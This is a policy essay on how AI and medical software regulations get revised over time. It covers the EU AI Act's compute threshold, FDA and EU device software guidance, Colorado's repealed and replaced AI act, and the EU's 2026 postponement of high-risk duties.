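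In a companion study, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose replacing compute with measured ability. Regulators would choose a varied set of benchmarks, such as tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. They would combine the scores into one number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that best captures how models differ. They would then pick a reference model, and any model that scored above it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

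This approach avoids the inference problem, at least if testers let the model reason for as long as customers can. But benchmarks date even faster than compute figures, and Hobbhahn and colleagues want the method updated every six months. They also discuss how to stop companies from deliberately doing badly on the tests, a temptation that does not arise with a count of operations. Developers would learn their status only after training, too late to plan for it. Earlier that year, the AI Office called benchmarks "too immature" to decide which models are general-purpose in its draft guidelines.

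The Commission seemed ready to act in early 2026. An internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Further work on the criteria for systemic risk was on a separate list of work to postpone. But on 9 April, with tens of models about to pass the threshold, the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

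The legislature amended the Act itself that July but did not change the threshold. The official consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. Days later the Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models. No revision has surfaced in the two and a half years since the threshold was adopted.

This is some evidence against the view that good drafting prevents ossification. The drafters foresaw the problem, gave the Commission a quick procedure and told it to use that procedure. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls this instruction a statutory duty, although the words "when necessary" leave the Commission to judge when the duty arises. Slow procedure cannot explain the result, because a delegated act proposed in October 2025 could have been in force by summer 2026.

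The experts' disagreement does more to explain why the Commission would wait. Growth in compute and limited staff are reasons to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since each year the same 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model. The use of compute at inference is another reason to lower it. The Act leans toward raising it, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which implies that the threshold should rise as those models improve. But any increase would release identifiable companies from safety duties just as enforcement began. By waiting, the Commission could avoid that choice, and developers already preparing to comply would at least know which rules applied to them.

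The critics' theory does not fit perfectly either. They expect firms that have paid to comply with an old rule to defend it, but here governments asked for relief on behalf of their firms and did not get it.

### What a first filter can tolerate

Defenders of the threshold reply that it does not have to be accurate, because it only decides which models officials look at first. In the EU, a developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It could therefore cover a reasoning model like R1 with a single decision, without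 changing the threshold for everyone.

This answers much of the inference objection in principle, and Erben and colleagues accept it as a reason not to insist on a perfect figure. The difficulty is workload. The Act lets a developer escape the classification only where its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, which works well when there are five models to consider. If 165 models pass the line by 2028 and most are unremarkable, officials would spend their time on rebuttals, and companies would have to prove that ordinary products are ordinary. To designate a small model, officials must first notice it and gather evidence of its abilities, which is work the compute threshold was supposed to spare them.

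An outdated threshold does less damage when it is too low than when it is too high, because it still covers the most powerful models. A low threshold burdens mid-sized developers, such as Mistral, and takes up the regulator's attention. There is little evidence of how large these burdens are, partly because the Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026.

The American state laws have no such mechanism. They define covered models by the 10^26 threshold, so a model is either covered or not, and California uses its revenue test to exempt small companies from the heavier duties. A small start-up with a very efficient reasoning model would fall outside the law altogether. Correcting that would need a new statute. The first formal advice on whether to seek one is due from California's Department of Technology by 1 January 2027.

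## Fifty years of revising medical device software rules

The compute thresholds are at most three years old, too new to show how such rules work over time. Medical device rules have a much longer record. The US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad power over devices in 1976, and European governments agreed on a general device law in 1993. Both sets of rules later had to cover software that their drafters had barely considered.

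Under American law, an instrument, machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The law also sorts devices into three classes, which FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) summarises. Class I devices must meet only general requirements, class II devices must also meet "special controls" written for their type, and class III devices need full approval before sale.

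Most class II products reach the market through a 510(k) notification. The maker has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. If no predicate exists, the maker can ask FDA to create a new category through the De Novo route.

Congress wrote this law for hardware, so it was not an early rule about software. Its history shows what happens when an established law has to cover a new technology, as AI laws will if they last. Europe's Rule 11, a 2017 provision written specifically for medical software, is closer to an early rule.

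### American guidance on software

In 1989 FDA drafted a general policy on when a computer program counts as a device and how the agency would regulate it, but never finalised it. FDA withdrew the draft in January 2005 because medical software had multiplied and diversified and the policy no longer dealt adequately with all the issues, according to FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022). In 2011 draft guidance, available as CDC's *FDA Draft Guidance for Mobile Medical Devices*, FDA called a single policy for all medical software impractical.

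The draft was not binding, but companies had used it for 15 years. Fish & Richardson's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'* describes how FDA removed the draft from its website and left the industry "somewhat in the dark". The agency classified some types of software one at a time. In September 2013 it published guidance on mobile apps, which it updated in 2015, 2019 and 2022.

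FDA also advises companies on what to file about their software when they seek permission to sell a product. It drafted this guidance for its reviewers in 1991 (FDA, *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices Containing Software*, 1996) and issued new versions in May 1998 and May 2005. The next version came 18 years later, in June 2023 (FDA, 2023).

The 2005 version was sensible for its time. FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005) asked companies to rate each product's "level of concern" by the worst foreseeable result of a failure, before counting any safeguards. The level was major if a flaw could lead to death or serious injury, even indirectly through wrong or late information. Major-level products needed the fullest documentation, while minor-level products could leave out the design specification and the list of known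 bugs.

This scale did not depend on any programming technique, which may help explain why it lasted. But none of the 11 kinds of document on FDA's list described a model's training data, which a reviewer of machine learning software would want to see first.

When FDA proposed a replacement for its 2005 guidance, a device lawyer named Thompson, writing for or quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, said that companies had in effect worked without guidance for several years because reviewers were no longer following the 2005 model. Reviewers could therefore ask about new risks without waiting for a revision, but companies could not learn from the published document what FDA would want. Start-ups had less help than established manufacturers, which could ask consultants or employees who had worked at FDA.

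### Congress blocks a revision

FDA also has to tell companies when an update to a product on sale requires a new 510(k). A federal regulation requires one for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". In January 1997, FDA published guidance on what that means.

In July 2011 FDA proposed stricter guidance on when a change to a device requires a new 510(k), and manufacturers said the number of filings would grow exponentially. In 2012 Congress responded in a way Sidley (2017) calls extraordinary, passing a law that withdrew the draft and required FDA to report back on the subject. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) replaced the original guidance in October 2017, almost 21 years after it was issued.

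FDA published a companion document on software, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the same day. It kept the format and most of the content of the 1997 guidance and aimed mainly to make it clearer. By a strict measure, then, the 1997 approach has had no substantive revision.

The lock-in theory predicts that established firms will resist changes to a rule they already follow, and here they did so successfully. However, they were defending a lenient interpretation against a stricter one, whereas the theory mostly concerns burdensome rules that keep out competitors. Guidance is formally the easiest instrument to change, but this episode shows that it can become very hard to change once an industry can get Congress to intervene.

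### The Cures Act and decision-support software

Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, 40 years after the original statute. The act removed several kinds of software from FDA's control, including some programs for hospital administration, healthy living and patient records, and some clinical decision-support software, which advises doctors and nurses about individual patients.

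Decision-support software escapes regulation only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about a patient's care.
4. It lets the professional review the reasons for its advice independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

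FDA took nearly three years to bring its existing software guidance into line with the act, according to its *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019). It amended its classification regulations in April 2021 and issued final guidance on the four conditions in September 2022. For almost six years after the act passed, developers of decision-support software did not have FDA's final interpretation of it.

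FDA then read the conditions narrowly. Software that gave a doctor a single recommendation, or a patient's risk score for a specific disease, remained a device. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with little basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

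FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reversed much of this on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that FDA will now generally leave software alone if it gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate. FDA will also allow some risk scores, such as one that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A similar tool that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours still needs FDA's review, and there is no clear rule for periods in between.

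For these products FDA relies on "enforcement discretion", meaning the software is still legally a device but the agency chooses not to enforce the law against it. A future commissioner could reverse that choice as quickly as this one made it. FDA also skipped public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for such a large change. They think FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety.

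The same day, FDA loosened its policy on wellness products. It had earlier warned the fitness wearable maker WHOOP that a feature estimating blood pressure was a medical device. The new policy allows such features if the company makes no medical claims. A day later, FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). FDA Commissioner Martin Makary also announced that the agency was developing a new regulatory framework for AI, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026).

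This revision took a little over three years, which is quick for device law. It also illustrates the drawback Dickinson attributes to government by guidance. A company that paid for FDA clearance of a risk score in 2024 may now compete with companies that need none, and neither can be sure the policy will last.

### The pre-certification pilot

In July 2017 FDA began testing a different approach, Software Precertification (Pre-Cert), which would assess companies as well as products. A developer that could show it built, tested and monitored software well would face a shorter review of each product, and perhaps no review of its least risky ones.

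FDA tested the Pre-Cert approach in two ways. Staff looked again at products the agency had already reviewed and asked whether an appraisal of the company could have replaced part of the file. For new products from companies that volunteered, staff assembled a mock Pre-Cert file and compared it with the ordinary De Novo review, which still determined whether the product could go on sale.

Several legal limits got in the way:

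- The Paperwork Reduction Act requires approval from the White House budget office before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, and FDA limited the pilot to nine companies.
- FDA could formally apply the new approach only to De Novo products, so few products qualified.
- Any special controls that it wrote for a De Novo product would also have bound every later manufacturer claiming equivalence to that product, whether or not it had joined the pilot.
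- FDA could not require participants to hand over any information that the law did not already demand.

In September 2022 FDA closed the Pre-Cert pilot, concluding that the approach was not practical under existing law and that a new one would need legislation. At least one expert had warned from the start that the agency lacked the authority, according to *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

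FDA's findings suggest that the statute was only part of the problem. Staff began the company appraisals without fixed criteria to avoid narrowing the design too soon, but the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The agency collected 250 possible performance indicators and metrics, such as those for defects, complaints and security, but struggled to turn nine companies' information into a consistent method. It also found that a company appraisal could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk products.

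The pilot therefore supports each side in part. The 1976 law stopped FDA from testing a new method properly, which supports the critics. But if Congress had written Pre-Cert into law in 2017, FDA would have had to run a national programme using a method that was still unreliable after five years of work.

### Retraining a model after clearance

Congress solved a narrower problem three months later, on 29 December 2022. Developers can usually improve a machine-learning model by retraining it on more data, but the improvement may be large enough to require a new 510(k). In April 2019 FDA had proposed a "predetermined change control plan", in which a company describes future changes in its first application and FDA approves them in advance. Congress wrote this idea into the device law.

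FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and published the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 4 December 2024, five years and eight months after the original proposal. It reissued the document in August 2025.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples shows how the procedure works. A hospital uses software that examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Suppose that the version FDA cleared finds 90% of misplaced tubes, and that a year later the developer retrains the model on new images. (The numbers here are invented.)

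Under the old procedure, the developer would follow these steps:

1. It asks whether it made the change in order to significantly improve safety or effectiveness. Finding more misplaced tubes is the whole purpose, so it probably needs a new 510(k).
2. It tests the retrained model and files evidence that the new version is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.
3. It keeps selling the old version until FDA clears the new one.
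4. It repeats the process the next time it retrains the model in a way that matters.

A developer in this position has good reason to release its improvements in batches, or to leave a working model unchanged. Meanwhile, hospitals would use a version that the developer knows how to improve.

Under the new procedure, the developer includes a plan in its first application, and FDA reviews it once. The plan describes the intended changes, here a higher detection rate and compatibility with more X-ray machines. It gives a protocol for collecting images, keeping test images separate from training images, retraining the model and checking the result. It also includes an assessment of the benefits and risks.

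Suppose the protocol sets two requirements: the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate must be above 90%, and false alarms must not increase. The developer tests the retrained model on 500 X-rays with misplaced tubes, and the model detects 470, or 94%. The confidence interval is about 92% to 96%, so the model meets the first requirement. If it also meets the second, the developer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without another application.

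If the developer had used only 100 such X-rays and the model had found 94 of them, the interval would have run from about 89% to 99%. The model would have failed despite having the same detection rate, because the evidence would have been weaker. The developer would have needed more test images before it could use the plan.

Suppose the developer then finds that the model can learn to spot a collapsed lung from the same images. The plan did not include this function, so the developer needs a new application however well the model performs. Departing from the agreed test method can also require a new application, even if the plan covers the change.

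Small declines can also add up. If FDA let each new version be two percentage points worse than the last, five updates could lower performance by ten points without any single update failing. In another of FDA's examples, a patient monitor that the developer retrains to reduce false alarms, the agency prevents this by comparing the new model's sensitivity with the original version's. The 2022 law similarly requires a competitor that uses the feeding-tube software as its predicate to compare its own product with the version before any planned changes.

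Planned-change approval therefore makes the rule more flexible without letting developers choose the standard for judging their own updates. It suits changes that a company can describe and test years ahead, but helps much less when the technology develops unexpectedly.

### Europe names software, then overcorrects

The 1993 European directive on medical devices mentioned software only as something a device might need to work. A 2007 amendment, which applied from March 2010, added software to the definition of a medical device and made clear that a program sold on its own could be one.

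The rules on risk classes took longer to catch up. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules* explains that Europe has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and that manufacturers of most products above class I must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether the product meets the law. Under the directive, manufacturers could place much stand-alone software in class I and certify it themselves.

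The EU replaced the directive with a regulation in April 2017, and Rule 11 of the new regulation applies specifically to software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The class depends on the harm a decision "may cause", regardless of how likely that harm is. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, examines the text in detail.

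Almost any medical decision can go badly wrong in some case, so the rule moved much software into higher risk classes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) notes that the rule affected most medical software, including most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions. The Johner Institute warned that the rule could further weaken Europe's capacity to innovate.

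In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a framework that sorts medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output determines what happens next. Rule 11, adopted three years later, used only the severity of possible harm. Lawmakers had a better model available, so ignorance about the technology does not explain this choice very well.

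A group of national device authorities published guidance on Rule 11 in October 2019 and revised it in June 2025. The guidance could explain the rule's terms and give examples, but only the legislature could lower a class that the regulation had fixed.

Legislators repeatedly postponed the regulation's full effect. They moved the start from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In March 2023 they gave many products certified under the old directives until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their class. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), companies still faced certification delays, and critics feared that patients would lose access to devices as manufacturers withdrew them.

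The extensions also discouraged companies from updating old software. A product keeps its extra time only if the manufacturer does not significantly change its design or intended purpose. A developer with an older diagnostic program could improve it significantly and need a new certificate at once, or keep selling the existing version for several more years. The extensions discouraged updates in this way more than Rule 11 did.

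The European Parliament asked for reform in October 2024, and the Commission was already evaluating the regulation that year, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. On 16 December 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, which would rewrite Rule 11 and, according to Medical Device Network, remove medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk category.

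Al Khayat, speaking for the Commission, said it wanted software classes to reflect clinical risk and match the framework of the regulators' forum, according to RAPS. Al Khayat admitted that turning a two-way table into legal wording was very complicated. COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health software, supports the aim but says that terms like "inform" and "drive" remain too open to interpretation.

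Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Baker McKenzie and Crowell & Moring expect lower classes for some software and less work for notified bodies. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that the proposal was still going through the legislative procedure in March 2026, and no adopted version has appeared since. Rule 11 has therefore remained unchanged for more than nine years, though many older products do not yet meet it.

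### How long each revision took

Intervals of more than a year are rounded to the nearest year.

| Rule | First version | Next version | Years between | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US definition of a device, as it covers software | 1976 | December 2016 | 40 | Statute |
| US duty to file again after a significant change | 1977 | December 2022, exception for planned changes | 45 | Statute |
| US draft policy on computer products | 1989 | January 2005, withdrawn | About 15 | Agency withdrew the draft |
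| US guidance on software filings | 1991 | May 1998 | 7 | Guidance |
| The same | May 1998 | May 2005 | 7 | Guidance |
| The same | May 2005 | June 2023 | 18 | Guidance |
| US guidance on filing again after a change | January 1997 | October 2017, mainly clarified | 21 | Guidance, after Congress blocked a draft |
| US guidance on mobile apps | September 2013 | 2015, 2019 and 2022 | 2 to 4 | Guidance |
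| US guidance on decision support | September 2022 | January 2026 | 3 | Guidance, without public comment |
| EU definition of a device | 1993 | 2007 | 14 | Directive |
| EU classes for stand-alone software | 2007 | 2017, Rule 11 | 10 | Regulation |
| EU Rule 11 | 2017 | None by December 2026 | 9 so far | Proposal pending |
| EU guidance on Rule 11 | October 2019 | June 2025 | 6 | Guidance |

The statutes changed slowly, as both critics and supporters of flexible design would expect. Regulators adapted mostly through guidance, but not always quickly. The two longest gaps between versions of American guidance were 18 and 21 years, both longer than the EU took to amend its device definition by legislation.

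### Did the old rules hold software back?

Critics can point to parts of the system that outlasted the conditions they suited. In 2022 FDA called the three device classes rigid and said the resulting requirements were not easy to amend as new information arrived. It asked for a new legal approach to software 46 years after Congress created the classes. The practice of comparing new products with old ones has also remained through every revision, and Congress built it into the 2022 law on planned changes.

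Judging a new product by its equivalence to an older one suits software poorly in one respect. Two programs may do the same job through entirely different methods, so equivalence may reveal little about how the new one fails. Keeping the practice is not necessarily a mistake, however, because comparison with a known product gives reviewers a benchmark and spares developers from proving everything from scratch, which matters most to small companies.

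The harm from these delays is harder to establish than the delays themselves. FDA reported in 2024 that it was receiving more and more applications for devices using AI, so the 1976 framework did not shut the technology out, but nobody can count the products that developers abandoned because of it. The European complaints about delays and withdrawals are more specific, but they concern all kinds of devices and stem mostly from the 2017 regulation's certification requirements.

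Defenders can answer that FDA learned from its own rules, though outside pressure also explains some of its revisions. Its 2019 proposal on planned changes led to public comments, workshops and a statute, and then to guidance that drew on plans companies had already submitted. FDA also revised its guidance more often after 2013 than before. But Congress forced one of those revisions by passing the Cures Act, and the January 2026 changes came with a deregulatory announcement from the commissioner. Experience alone does not seem to make an agency revise promptly.

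Those who emphasise design are right that the route for revising a rule matters, but an easy route was not enough. FDA could have replaced its 2005 guidance at any time, and for most of 18 years it did not. As with the EU's compute threshold, officials could revise the rule but had no deadline for doing so.

### What carries over to AI law

The 1976 definition of a device is a useful example for AI legislators. It was based on a product's purpose, so it covered medical software that nobody had imagined, and Congress needed to amend it mainly to exclude some software. FDA's 2024 guidance still defined AI by "human-defined objectives", a phrase that the OECD had dropped a year earlier, but this did little harm because the rules for a product depended on whether it was a medical device. Defining products by purpose works less well for general-purpose models, as the EU's 2021 draft of the AI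 Act showed.

Planned-change approval transfers more easily, and the AI Act already contains a version of it. Changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not trigger a new assessment if the provider set them out in advance and had them assessed. However, this approach needs an agreed measure of performance, which exists for detecting misplaced feeding tubes but not for the safety of a general-purpose agent.

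Legislators who want regulators to experiment through sandboxes or other pilots should give them the power to collect information, enrol enough participants and keep temporary conditions from binding everyone else. FDA had none of these powers for Pre-Cert, and five years of work produced less evidence than it could have.

References to outside standards need the same care. A US regulation on device makers' quality systems made the 2016 edition of an international standard, ISO 13485, binding in February 2026, when that edition was about ten years old.

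The largest difference between medical software and AI models is the pace of change. Regulators could leave device guidance alone for years because much medical software did a fixed job and changed gradually. FDA took three years to revise its decision-support guidance, which is fast for medical devices but would be slow for AI models. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year, it would become 125 times bigger in that time.

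AI regulators also start with less authority. The FDA can keep a new device off the market until the maker supplies evidence, so its reviewers could ask about machine learning even while the written guidance dated from 2005. Most AI laws give officials no such checkpoint, and outdated rules leave a larger gap in oversight when regulators cannot ask new questions about each product before release.

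## AI laws rewritten before they took effect: Colorado and the EU

Colorado's legislators repealed the first broad state AI law 47 days before companies had to comply with it. The EU's legislators postponed the AI Act's largest set of duties just before the first of them would have begun. Critics fear that an early AI law will bind companies for too long, and defenders expect officials and companies to learn by applying it, but both assume that the law will take effect.

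### How Colorado's first law fell

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024 and urged legislators in a letter to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. The act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact from the use of an AI system. Legislators tried to amend it but could agree only on moving the start date to 30 June 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

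Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the act violated free speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague, and denied equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. It argued that the act denied equal protection because it pushed developers to discriminate by race and sex to avoid unequal results, while exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity. An official quoted by the Justice Department (2026) said such laws "force AI models to produce false results". The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought this was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since Executive Order 14365, in which President Trump set out a process for discouraging and challenging such laws. The firm still advised employers to prepare for 30 June.

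A court order of 27 April blocked enforcement, according to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, reports that the state's attorney general had agreed to the halt in a joint filing with xAI, and that the judge approved it within hours. The legislature acted before any court had decided xAI's four claims.

The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, was signed on 14 May, 13 days after it was introduced, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It had sponsors from both parties.

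### The two Colorado laws, duty by duty

Colorado's 2024 AI act and its replacement both concern consequential decisions and distinguish developers, who make the technology, from deployers, who use it on people. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) notes that the 2024 act would have required deployers to run a risk-management programme. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops that requirement and several others.

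| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Any computation on personal data that materially influences a consequential decision |
| Areas of life | Education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same, without legal services |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination | None, though existing discrimination law still applies |
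| Impact assessments | By deployers, every year and after major changes | None |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Intended uses, training data, limits, and tests for discrimination | Intended uses, categories of training data, limits, and instructions for human review |
| Notice to the person | Before the decision, with reasons after a bad outcome | Before the decision, with an explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome |
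| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |

Suppose a Denver letting company with 80 employees buys a tool that scores rental applicants and rejects anyone below 50. Under the 2024 act, the company would have had to assess the tool's purpose, data and risk of discrimination before relying on it, and again each year. If it found that the tool was unlawfully rejecting one ethnic group more often than others, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

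Under the 2026 act, the company must post a notice where people apply. When it rejects somebody, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it, and to tell the applicant how to correct errors and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the score.

This works well if the tool has confused the applicant with a stranger who was once evicted, but badly if the tool is unfair to a whole group, because no single letter would reveal the pattern and nobody has to look for it. An applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but would first have to suspect discrimination. The 2024 act would clearly have done more to build testing infrastructure, since it would have made thousands of deployers examine their tools.

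The new law is broader in one respect, because it does not depend on a definition of AI, but it exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. The credit union's spreadsheet with hand-picked weights would probably be exempt, since a manager looks at every case it refers. The version with weights from a regression is less clearly exempt, because the act does not define machine learning and many people would count regression as a simple form of it.

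Legislators built some flexibility into the replacement. The attorney general must write rules on the explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and may clarify what "materially influence" means. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, but that provision expires on 1 January 2030. The requirement for the attorney general to report on enforcement each year expires with it, so the legislature can expect only two reports, in January 2028 and January 2029. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

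The act should take effect on 1 January 2027. When Polis signed it, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit, then pending, could push that date back.

### Why the EU's duties waited on standards

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, the companies that put them on the market, to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it gives no figure for accuracy. If software for sorting job applications agrees with experienced recruiters 85% of the time, the provider cannot tell from the text whether that is enough, or whether agreement with recruiters is the right measure. Harmonised standards were meant to settle such questions, and a provider that followed them would be presumed to comply.

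Standards also affect who checks a product. Some EU product laws let manufacturers certify their own goods if they apply harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it also applies standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Otherwise it needs an independent assessor, called a notified body, and national governments were also late in setting up the system for approving these bodies.

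The original timetable was optimistic. The Commission gave the drafters 23 months, about a third of the average time, for a subject with few settled methods. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then a revised one that August.

CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard, EN 18286, in June 2026 and published it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it gained legal force on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal. That was 41 months after the request, which was well under the average but 18 months late.

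CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers a company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, documenting and maintaining AI systems. A provider can follow it completely and still not know how accurate its software must be. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still in development in October. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the drafting process remains in dispute, which matters because the drafters will largely decide what "appropriate" means.

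### What the EU changed in July 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed Parliament on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal dates it 8 July and published it on 24 July. (The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May as the adoption date, which is earlier than either vote.)

| Duty | Original date | New date |
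|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
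| Ban on AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay improved the sequence slightly. Under the original dates, the sandboxes could have opened on the same day that hiring and credit systems had to comply, leaving no time to learn from them. Now the sandboxes must open at least four months before those systems have to comply.

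Under the Commission's November 2025 proposal, the high-risk duties would have started once the Commission found that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. Parliament and the Council removed this trigger and kept the dates. Companies now have fixed deadlines, but the law does not provide for a delay if the standards are late again.

Lawmakers also used the amendment to add duties, such as the new ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nudes. A provider breaks the rule if it built its system for that purpose, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without making significant technical changes. An image generator with effective filters is therefore legal, even if somebody occasionally defeats them. A user breaks the rule only by deliberately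 making such material.

Other amendments loosened the Act. Since February 2025, it had required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills to use AI systems in an informed way. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component and let more small companies use simplified paperwork. They moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach and told the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028.

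The core requirements for high-risk systems and the definition of AI kept almost the same wording. Lawmakers did not change the dates for general-purpose models or the 10^25 compute threshold. But they gave the Commission a new delegated power, which it must use by August 2027, to switch off individual duties where another product law already gives equal protection.

### What the extra months let through

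Postponing a duty can permanently exempt some products. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. One sale exempts the whole model, so a company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the requirements. A rival that launches two days later must meet all of them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

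The 16-month delay therefore exempts every system that reaches the market in those months, until its developer changes it significantly. Products that developers update often may lose the exemption quickly. But the exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes, as Europe's extensions did for makers of old medical software.

Both rewritten laws also leave a gap around general-purpose tools. In the EU, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must supply documents, disclose known failures and give technical access, and now risks a fine if it refuses. But it owes none of this if it clearly stated that nobody should use its system for high-risk purposes. Colorado exempts a general chatbot if its maker does not market it for consequential decisions and has a usage policy that forbids using it for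 them. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model could therefore have to meet these duties without the information it needs. Drafters had noticed this problem in 2021.

### Who paid for duties that did not arrive

Critics can fairly say that the companies that took these laws most seriously lost the most, though how much they lost is hard to say. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance would cost €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems. That is a forecast, and actual spending by July 2026 could be much higher or lower.

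The estimate still helps separate the loss from spending early from the loss from redoing work. A firm with five such systems would spend about €119,000 to €202,000. If it did all the work by August 2026 and the work remains usable, the delay costs it only the use of that money for 16 months, or roughly €8,000 to €13,500 at 5% interest. If later standards make it redo half the work, it loses €60,000 to €101,000. So the loss depends mostly on how far the final standards differ from what careful companies guessed.

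Colorado's companies lost more of what they had spent, because the duties are gone. Their notices, technical documents and records will still be useful under the new act. Impact assessments and risk programmes have no legal function under it, although a company might use them to defend itself against a discrimination claim. Companies that followed Proskauer's advice were still preparing in late April, three weeks before the repeal.

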